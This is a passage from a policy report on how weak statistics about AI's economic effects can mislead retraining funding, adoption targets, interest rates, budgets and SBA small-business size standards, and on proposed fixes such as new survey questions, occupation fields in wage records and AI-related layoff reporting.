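| Adoption targets and rankings | Share of firms using AI | Light and heavy use count the same | Overstates how much work AI does | Subsidies for token use |
| Growth, budgets and interest rates | Investment and productivity | Imported equipment, unrecorded capital | Investment overstates AI's contribution; productivity can err either way | Plans based on the wrong growth rate |
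| Rules written in industry codes | A code plus revenue or headcount | AI developers share codes with other firms | Some big developers count as small | Big firms take help meant for small ones |

Some of these errors have already occurred, while others are only predictions.

### Retraining and income support

In the United States, local boards that spend federal training money must link it to occupations in demand, which they identify partly from official job projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes national projections for the next ten years, and states make their own.

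The occupation code a board assigns to a training course can decide whether the course looks worthwhile. In the projections for 2024–2034, employment of computer programmers falls by 6%, while employment of software developers and testers grows by 15%. A short coding course could lead to either occupation, so a board would see it as a good investment if it matched the course to developers but a poor one if it matched the course to programmers.

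Even an accurate projection can mislead people who are starting out, because it covers workers of every age. Suppose a correct projection for an area implies 15 new developer jobs a year, plus 50 openings from people leaving the occupation. A college that trains 60 developers a year seems well matched to those 65 openings. If employers start filling half of those openings with experienced people from elsewhere, only about 32 remain for the college's graduates. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this kind of split between young and experienced workers.

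The figures are therefore likely to show changes late. The main employer survey combines three years of answers, so boards could keep funding a course well after junior hiring has fallen. They may also fund too little training for new kinds of AI work, because an occupation without a code has no official projection.

Legislators have also used occupational data to exaggerate job losses. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders and the minority staff of the Senate's labour committee warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They produced the estimate by asking ChatGPT to assess federal job descriptions, much as researchers build exposure scores, and cited it in support of proposals such as a 32-hour working week. Those proposals may have merit for other reasons, but the figure was not a forecast of job losses.

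Ordinary unemployment insurance depends much less on such data because it pays people who have lost a job whether the cause was AI or a recession. A special scheme for workers displaced by AI would depend on the data more, because it would have to identify which job losses AI had contributed to. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, required the Labor Department to establish that foreign trade had contributed to their job losses. An AI scheme with a similar test would miss graduates whom nobody hired, because they have no lost job to attribute to AI.

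### Adoption targets and international rankings

The European Union wants at least 75% of its businesses to use cloud computing, data analysis or AI by 2030. A firm needs only one of the three to count, so the EU could meet the target even if no firm used AI. Suppose 50% of firms use cloud computing, 40% use data analysis and 20% use AI. The share using at least one could be anywhere from 50%, if every firm using data analysis or AI also uses cloud computing, to 100%, if the groups overlap as little as possible.

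People often shorten the goal to "75% of firms using AI", which misstates how far the EU is from meeting it. Against that shortened version, the EU's 2025 AI adoption rate of 20% appears to be 55 percentage points short.

Forecasts based on old adoption figures can mislead officials. In July 2024, the European Commission warned that only 17% of EU businesses would use AI by 2030 on current trends. Adoption passed 17% in 2025. The forecast relied on a trend from years when adoption had barely moved, before generative AI had spread widely among businesses. Officials who relied on it would have underestimated adoption and might have subsidised purchases that firms were about to make anyway.

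A target based on the adoption rate can also encourage the wrong kind of support. A ministry could raise the rate more by persuading 1,000 firms to buy one chatbot subscription each than by helping one carmaker reorganise its factories. The EU survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up most European businesses. In Britain, firms that small report lower AI use than larger ones, so a government could meet a target for larger firms and still fall well short across all businesses.

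International rankings can lead to similar mistakes. A German minister comparing official figures for 2025 would conclude that German firms were ahead of American ones in adopting AI, while surveys of executives and workers point the other way. An American official who ignored the BTOS wording change of November 2025 would see a sudden surge in adoption. Both are possible policy errors rather than documented ones. A government that already plans to help small firms use AI might choose the same programme whether its country ranked fifth or tenth.

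### Growth, budgets and interest rates

Central banks try to judge how much an economy can produce without adding to inflation. If AI has raised productivity, the economy can grow faster before interest rates need to rise. A common rule of thumb, the Taylor rule, shows how a mistake about productivity can affect rates. It includes this term:

change in suggested interest rate = ½ × change in estimated output gap

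The output gap is the percentage by which actual output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose a central bank wrongly believes AI has raised sustainable growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. After three years, it will overestimate the economy's capacity by about 1.5%. If its interest-rate rule gives the output gap a weight of 0.5, the suggested rate will be 0.75 percentage points too low. If the improvement is real but the bank misses it, the suggested rate will be 0.75 points too high. In practice the error may be smaller, because faster growth also tends to raise the interest rate that keeps inflation steady.

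The Federal Reserve has faced both situations. The economist Athanasios Orphanides found that officials in the 1970s overestimated what the economy could produce, partly because they were slow to recognise a fall in productivity growth. Their policy was too loose and contributed to inflation. In 1996, Fed chair Alan Greenspan resisted pressure to raise rates because he believed official statistics were missing productivity gains. Fed staff had found that the data implied falling productivity in many service industries, which seemed implausible. Later figures largely supported Greenspan.

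Greenspan was right to distrust weak productivity figures in 1996, but the same judgment would have been wrong in the 1970s. Current data don't show which period is more like the present, because in the San Francisco Fed's estimates, output per hour points to a productivity revival much more strongly than total factor productivity does. Policymakers may still be tempted to follow Greenspan's example with AI. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Fed, had argued two months earlier that AI would help hold down inflation.

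Small errors in estimates of productivity growth also matter for budgets. Suppose a government with a $30 trillion economy expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to growth each year for ten years. Output would be 0.1% higher in the first year and 1% higher in the tenth, which adds up to about $1.65 trillion over the decade. If taxes take 17% of that, the government will expect about $280 billion in extra revenue. If the extra growth doesn't happen, the government will have to borrow that amount, raise taxes or cut spending.

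Investment figures that ignore imports overstate both AI's direct contribution to GDP and the direct damage if the boom ends. If companies cancel $100 billion of equipment orders, including $70 billion of imports, GDP falls directly by $30 billion. A budget office that expected a $100 billion fall might recommend too large a stimulus, although a simultaneous stock-market crash could do far more harm than the cancelled orders.

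Central banks can correct some of these errors without knowing how much AI contributes. For example, they can raise interest rates if inflation rises. A permanent tax cut based on expected AI growth is harder to reverse.

### Rules written in industry codes

The US Small Business Administration sets the maximum size at which a company counts as small. Small companies can get federally backed loans, bid for contracts reserved for them and avoid some regulatory requirements. Because the limits vary by NAICS code, the choice of code can determine whether a company legally counts as small.

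OMB designs NAICS solely for statistics, without considering the needs of agencies that use it for other purposes. According to an earlier SBA rule, *Small business size standards*, OMB's 1997 decision adopting NAICS barred its use in administrative, regulatory or tax programmes unless the head of the agency first approved it. Such uses are now common. For example, the Department of Defense notes that some states offer tax incentives to businesses in particular NAICS industries.

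SBA's *Small Business Size Standards* (2026), a rule proposed in the Federal Register on 20 August, would replace nearly 1,000 size limits with 338, mostly by giving one limit to all industries that share the first four digits of their code. It would also raise most limits. SBA estimates that the number of employers counted as small would grow by 114,541, or 1.8%. These are the changes for the codes most likely to contain AI producers:

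| NAICS code | Current limit | Proposed limit | Additional small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513210, software publishers | $47 million in revenue | 3,600 employees | 741 |
| 541511, custom programming | $34 million in revenue | $531 million in revenue | 1,343 |
| 518210, computing infrastructure | $40 million in revenue | $402 million in revenue | 704 |
| 541715, physical, engineering and life sciences research | 1,000 employees | 2,800 employees | 133 |
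| 334413, semiconductors | 1,250 employees | 2,800 employees | 18 |

The figures don't show how many of these firms work on AI. SBA (2026) cited semiconductor makers as an example of its support for industries critical to American strength, but a chip designer without a factory may be classified under a wholesale code with a different size limit.

CSIS's *What SBA’s New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (2026) points out that merging categories can make limits less precise. For AI developers, though, the higher limits matter more than the mergers. Software publishing and computing infrastructure are each the only industry in their four-digit group, so they would not be merged with any others. Custom programming would share a limit with three other computer services, but all four already have limits between $34 million and $37 million. AI developers already share codes with very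 different firms, and the new limits would make that matter more.

Suppose an AI developer has 2,500 employees and its revenue over five years was $20 million, $80 million, $250 million, $600 million and $1.3 billion. Reed Smith's *SBA proposes small business size-standards overhaul* (2026) explains that SBA averages revenue over five years and employment over 24 months. The developer's average revenue is $450 million, about a third of its latest annual figure. Under today's limits, it is too large to qualify as a small business in any of the industry codes that might fit it. Under the proposal, it would qualify in software publishing, custom programming and research, but not in computing infrastructure.

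For a federal contract, whether a company counts as small depends on the industry code the government assigns to that contract. The same developer could therefore be small for a software contract and large for a computing contract. The law also requires a small business to be independently owned and not dominant in its field, which should exclude the biggest AI companies and the AI subsidiaries of large groups.

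The proposed switch from revenue to headcount for software publishers would suit AI developers especially poorly. According to CSIS, the SBA considered a major simplification in 2004 but concluded that it could distort results for firms with very high revenue and few workers. AI could make such firms more common.

The law requires SBA to measure the size of service businesses by revenue. According to SmallGovCon's *SBA Proposes Monumental Changes to Small Business Size Standards (Part 2)* (2026), SBA wants to switch industries to headcount if they focus on transferring ownership or control of physical objects, and it includes software publishers in this group. That description doesn't fit a company that sells online access to a model well. SBA argues that headcount is more stable, because inflation or one large contract can push a company over a revenue limit.

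### Who would gain from the new limits

SBA estimates that 37,002 of the newly small firms held federal contracts worth more than $71 billion in total in fiscal year 2025, about 8% of the $883 billion the government spent on contracts that year. The government aims to award small businesses at least 23% of the value of its prime contracts. The reported share could rise by several percentage points even if the same firms kept the same contracts, much as reported AI adoption rose when the Census Bureau broadened its question.

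The proposal also gives two very different counts for the same code, 541519 ("other computer related services"). SBA's comparison of size limits shows 203 more small firms, but its analysis of contracts lists 2,247 newly small firms. The first count uses Census data on businesses by industry, while the second uses codes attached to government purchases, so a consultancy that sold one computer service could appear only in the second. An official who used the first count to predict competition for these contracts would expect far too little. The contract table also mislabels 561720, the code for janitorial services, as social science research.

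The effect on competition is still a prediction, but earlier, smaller increases in the size standards provide some evidence. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Trump's New SBA Size Standards will Hurt Small Businesses* (2026) cites research that found smaller firms lost revenue, filed fewer patents and closed more often after larger firms in their industry became eligible. Young, highly productive firms suffered most. An AI start-up with 40 employees could face the same problem if it had to compete with a 3,000-person developer for contracts reserved for small firms.

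The proposal would also help some growing firms. A contractor that outgrows its present limit loses access to reserved contracts while still much smaller than its new competitors, and CSIS notes that some firms have turned down business to avoid this. Higher limits would let them grow more before losing access. The change could also take work from the largest technology companies, because agencies must generally reserve a contract if at least two small firms can do it. SmallGovCon expects that companies such as Microsoft and Google will be unable to bid on many contracts as a result.

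The proposed SBA size limits could affect privacy regulation as well as contracts. Texas's privacy law exempts firms that the SBA defines as small from most of its requirements. If Texas applies the new limits, a software publisher with 3,600 employees and data on millions of people could qualify for the exemption. Comments on the proposal closed on 21 September 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

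### When better figures would not change the decision

More precise codes would not necessarily lead SBA to set lower limits for AI developers. Its new method produced lower limits for 45 industries, and the agency rejected all of them. For wired and wireless telecommunications, the calculated limit was 750 employees, but SBA kept the current 1,500. It argued that reductions would take help away from existing small firms and slow economic growth. In its previous review, the agency also kept 492 limits that its analysis suggested might be lowered, citing the pandemic.

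Waiting for better data also has drawbacks. The next regular NAICS revision after 2027 is due in 2032, but the law requires SBA to review its limits every five years. A call-centre agent who has lost a job needs income now, and a central bank must set interest rates at its next meeting with whatever figures it has.

Better data are most valuable when plausible results would lead to different decisions and a mistake would be hard to undo. Gaps in the data therefore justify caution about permanent tax cuts that depend on AI growth, but they are a weak reason to delay a six-month training grant that the government can stop. Officials can also fill some gaps without new statistics. For example, a training board that doubts the projections for programmers can ask local employers how many beginners they hired last year.

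## Which repairs have been proposed, and what would each reveal?

Most of the American proposals would add questions to existing surveys or connect records that agencies already hold, so agencies wouldn't have to wait for new industry codes, occupation codes or satellite accounts. Goldschlag published the fullest list, with eleven recommendations, in June 2026. The table sorts the main proposals by what they would reveal.

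| What it would show | Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes AI | Count likely AI start-ups among applications for employer tax numbers | Suggested; a prototype exists |
| Which firms use AI, and for what | Ask about AI in the ABS every year and run a long BTOS supplement every year | Suggested; both have run irregularly |
| Which workers use AI | Add questions to the Current Population Survey (CPS) | Suggested |
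| How much firms spend on AI | Ask about AI expenses in the Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Adopted for the survey covering 2025; results still to come |
| Where AI fits into people's days | Add questions to the American Time Use Survey | Scheduled for January 2027 |
| How much firms use AI models | Collect usage data from AI companies | Suggested |
| Which occupations are growing or shrinking | Add occupations to wage records | Adopted in Washington state; suggested nationally |
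| Whether AI users hire or cut more than other firms | Link survey answers to employment records, or add AI questions to the job openings survey | Suggested |
| How graduates in each subject fare | Link more university records to employment records | Exists for some states and colleges; expansion suggested |
| Which layoffs employers attribute to AI | Ask about AI in layoff notices | In force in New York and Connecticut; scheduled in California for July 2027; national bills pending |

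### Spending instead of a yes or no

Asking firms whether they use AI will become less informative as AI spreads. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics, summarising a January 2025 discussion among 40 economists and other experts, warned that all businesses might soon answer "yes". The internet is a precedent. By the end of 2000, 89% of American businesses with at least 100 employees used it for basic purposes such as email, but only 13% had advanced uses such as online sales. Comparing users with non-users would by then have revealed little, because the few remaining non-users were unusual firms.

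Spending figures would distinguish a bank with one subscription from one that spends millions. The Census Bureau plans to ask about AI expenses in many sectors in the 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. It collects part of the survey by establishment, so it may also learn where firms spend the money. But the latest data available in mid-2026 were for 2023, and if that delay continues, the 2025 figures will still be unavailable in mid-2027.

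The total will depend on what firms' accountants count. A bank can easily report its chatbot subscription, but most of the cost of its fraud model is its own analysts' wages, and an assistant bundled with office software has no separate price. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) asked the Bureau to count subscriptions, usage fees and the cost of in-house development, and to test separate questions on tools for staff and tools for customers. It also objected to a plan to drop details of software spending from the survey. If the Bureau has gone ahead with that plan, economists will find it harder to tell whether AI spending is replacing other software spending or adding to it.

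The AEA committee's summary also suggests distinguishing between firms that build AI, firms that hire outside specialists to supply it, and firms that buy products containing it. The bank would belong to more than one group. The groups are also becoming harder to separate, because some software now lets customers build their own AI agents with little programming.

### Asking workers

Worker surveys can detect the use of free AI assistants that managers miss, but the Current Population Survey (CPS) has no questions about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes adding three short monthly questions on whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The CPS already records employment, hours and earnings, so researchers could compare these outcomes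 directly between users and non-users instead of relying on exposure scores.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked workers' reported AI use to detailed occupations and tasks, and found that exposure scores explain only some of the variation in use. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it.

The CPS covers roughly 60,000 households, which is enough to estimate national rates but not rates for small occupations. It includes only a few dozen young software developers, and dividing them into AI users and non-users would leave even smaller groups.

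The think tank also wants a longer annual supplement, including a question on how many extra hours people would need to do the same work without AI. Someone who works 38 hours and would need 40 without AI saves 5% of their time. That figure is the worker's own guess, and it doesn't show whether the employer gained anything. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that the Census Bureau has already released some data on time savings.

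The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey in January 2027. In this survey, people describe how they spent a single day, including housework and leisure, so it could pick up uses of AI that business surveys miss, such as planning a holiday. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a blueprint by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, recommends using the survey to measure the time that AI saves at home and estimating what that time is worth. Recording only the minutes people spend with AI would not show how much time they save, because ten minutes with an assistant might replace two hours of work or none.

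The Foundation for American Innovation wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to include AI questions in the first round of its next National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which starts interviewing a new group in 2027 and would follow them for decades. Researchers could then compare the careers of people who used AI early with those of people who didn't. If the questions were added later, researchers would have no record of the group's AI use at the start.

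### The dispute over the job openings survey

In its monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many openings, hires, resignations and layoffs they had. In spring 2026, nine senators from both parties urged the statistical agencies to also use the survey to collect the number of hires and layoffs related to AI, and the occupations and pay of people who joined or left a firm.

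Goldschlag supports adding questions about AI. If employers reported whether they use it, the Bureau could almost immediately compare hiring and layoffs at employers that use AI and those that don't. He would also consider asking how many hires and departures were due to AI. The BTOS shows only whether employment rose or fell because of AI, so a count would be an improvement, at least while managers can still tell which hires and departures AI caused.

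The Foundation for American Innovation would give JOLTS a low priority and improve wage records first. It mainly objects to asking employers for occupations and pay. Employers now report only totals, and describing individual workers would take much longer and could lead some to stop responding. Only about 7,000–8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, so figures for a single occupation would still be based on few workers. By contrast, employers already send the states quarterly wage records for almost every employee.

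The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Goldschlag also opposes collecting occupation data through JOLTS and wants it to come from administrative records. They still disagree about whether a few short AI questions are worth adding. Wage records could show that firms had hired fewer programmers, but not whether those firms used AI. A yes-or-no question in JOLTS would fill part of that gap at little cost. If a quarter of 7,500 respondents used AI, the Bureau would have about 1,900 users to compare with other firms, enough for a rough national figure but not for detailed industries.

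### Occupations in wage records

Most states' wage records list each worker's employer and earnings but not occupation, hours or place of work. If a worker's quarterly earnings fell from $15,000 to $12,000, adding hours to the records would show whether the employer had cut the hourly rate or the hours.

If these records included occupations, the Census Bureau could add them to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which use the records to report jobs, earnings, hires and departures about nine months later. Analysts could then follow small occupations by industry and area, and combine the results with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). They would see job losses much sooner than in the three-year employer survey, but they would not see changes in the remaining workers' tasks.

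Goldschlag describes two ways to get workers' occupations. States can require employers to report them, as Washington does, or the Census Bureau can take them from the occupation line on people's income tax returns. Using tax returns would spare employers extra work, but people file them once a year and write down one occupation, even if they changed jobs or held two. State reporting would tie the occupation to the job, but many states would have to agree on a common format.

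The federal government has limited power over these state records. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Congress require the extra fields, pay for new computer systems, or offer states a model law. The House Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 only recommends that the Labor Department develop common data standards.

The National Directory of New Hires, which the federal government already maintains, could provide faster data. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states forward the reports to the directory at least twice a month. Goldschlag proposes combining the directory with the quarterly data. This would be especially useful for studying young workers, since the evidence so far points more to slower hiring than to layoffs.

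### Connecting AI use to jobs

Occupation data would improve studies based on exposure scores, but researchers would still have to guess which firms use AI. Goldschlag therefore wants the Census Bureau to link firms' answers in the ABS and BTOS to its employer-employee records. If a bank reported adopting AI in 2025, the linked data could show whether it then hired fewer people under 25 and whether any decline began before adoption. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center made a similar recommendation to a Senate subcommittee, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

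Approved researchers can already match the surveys to other records in secure data centres. The proposal would regularly publish statistics based on these matches. It would work best if the Census Bureau asked about AI in the ABS every year, because the current gaps between questions can make it unclear which year a firm adopted AI. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics considers the detail of the ABS worth the delay, since effects on productivity and employment are likely to take years. Goldschlag would improve both surveys and use the BTOS for faster results.

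Linked records could also help researchers track new graduates, who may have no occupation to classify. The Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data show graduates' jobs and earnings by subject and college, but coverage varies greatly by state because each institution must agree to take part. With wider coverage, researchers could follow graduates of AI-exposed subjects from many more colleges.

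To track new firms, Goldschlag suggests expanding a prototype that uses software to find AI-related businesses among applications for employer tax numbers. This would reveal AI producers and firms designed around AI before they appear in most surveys. But some applicants would never hire anyone, so the Bureau would have to publish them as potential start-ups.

### Layoff notices

Employers planning large layoffs must usually give advance notice, and some states now want those notices to mention AI. New York added a question about it in 2025. About a year later, no employer had cited AI in a notice, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. New York has about 6% of the country's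 jobs, so its proportional share of the AI-attributed cuts would be around 8,500.

The two sources don't cover the same layoffs, but that is unlikely to explain a count of zero. Employers may be more willing to mention AI to investors than in a legal document. Guidance on what counts is also unclear, as the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella.

Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's law, SB 951, takes effect in July 2027 and also requires the state to publish quarterly totals and study AI's effect on hiring. That study could matter more than the totals because the totals leave out jobs that disappear without a layoff. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill under which private employers would report how AI affects their workforce. In late August, supporters were still asking the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson,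 Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

### What AI companies could share

The most ambitious proposal in the Brookings blueprint is an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. AI companies already count the tokens, or small pieces of text, that their models process. They would convert these counts into a common unit and report totals by industry code and location. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the measurement and privacy rules. Firms that use AI would have no new forms to fill in, and officials would get figures much sooner than from an annual survey.

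Goldschlag doubts that AI developers have the information to assign the right industry codes, since a customer account may cover a whole firm rather than a single establishment. Developers may also attribute a bank's use of a chatbot it bought from another company to the software industry. Goldschlag proposes instead that developers give statistical agencies confidential lists of their business customers. The agencies could match these lists to their own registers, as they already do with firms that hold patents, and then compare employment and productivity at heavy and light users.

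The index would also rise if models became wordier without doing any more work, and it might omit models that a bank runs on its own computers. Bick and colleagues found that measures of conversation content based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share.

Goldschlag wants AI companies to use a standard method for turning conversations into figures on tasks. A standard method would make their results comparable, but companies would still decide whether to take part. The AEA committee's summary reports that boards worry about data security, intellectual property and findings that outsiders could trace to the firm. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI are the least willing to share data, voluntary schemes will make AI look less harmful to employment than it is.

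### Where the political support stands

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the three main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market. It also proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to coordinate the work. Congress then told the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a directive attached to the 2026 budget, to track jobs lost and created because of AI. These measures give agencies a reason to act, but most of the specific survey changes remain suggestions.

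The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, goes furthest on measurement. According to Roll Call, it would add AI questions to federal surveys, establish the research hub, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, encourage companies to share data, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and a subcommittee discussed it at a hearing on 29 July 2026. No further action appears to have followed by early December.

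The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also establish the hub, but it began as a 269-page draft that two House members released for comment on 4 June (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July, one of them introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bill's provisions as audits, incident reports and risk assessments for AI developers and does not mention workforce statistics, so the measurement proposals may have been dropped. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

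A narrower bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. New York's experience suggests that the bill would need a precise definition of an AI-related layoff and a way to check what employers report.

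### What the repairs would cost

Every additional question takes respondents' time. If a longer form reduced the number of businesses completing JOLTS from 7,500 to 6,000, random error would grow by about 12%. The greater danger, as with the BTOS, is that the firms that didn't answer would differ from those that did.

If a few extra fields were added to wage records, nearly every employer in the country would have to fill them in. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this would be far less trouble than describing workers in a survey, which is plausible for any one employer. Much of the effort would come at the start, when a firm with 40 job titles would have to match each to an occupation code. Software could suggest the codes, but a systematic mistake would then spread to thousands of firms.

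Agencies would have to do this work on strained budgets. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* reports that years of funding cuts, accelerated by the Trump administration, are weakening the Bureau of Labor Statistics while response rates to one of its key surveys decline. Linking existing records avoids new questionnaires, but it needs skilled staff, legal agreements and time to check the matches. If money is short, keeping the existing surveys reliable should come first, because unreliable survey answers would make the linked records unreliable too.

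Confidentiality limits what agencies can publish even when they have the data. A table of reporters' pay by county could reveal the payroll of the only local newspaper. Agencies would have to suppress or blur such figures, so researchers would still need secure access to the detailed records.

New wording can also break a series, as it did in the BTOS in November 2025. The AEA committee's summary recommends asking about broad types of technology and avoiding jargon that will soon go out of date. Some changes will still be necessary, and agencies can measure their effect by asking half the sample the old question and the other half the new one. With 10,000 replies to each version, the Census Bureau could have measured the seven-point jump in its AI rate to within about one point, or slightly more after allowing for survey weights.
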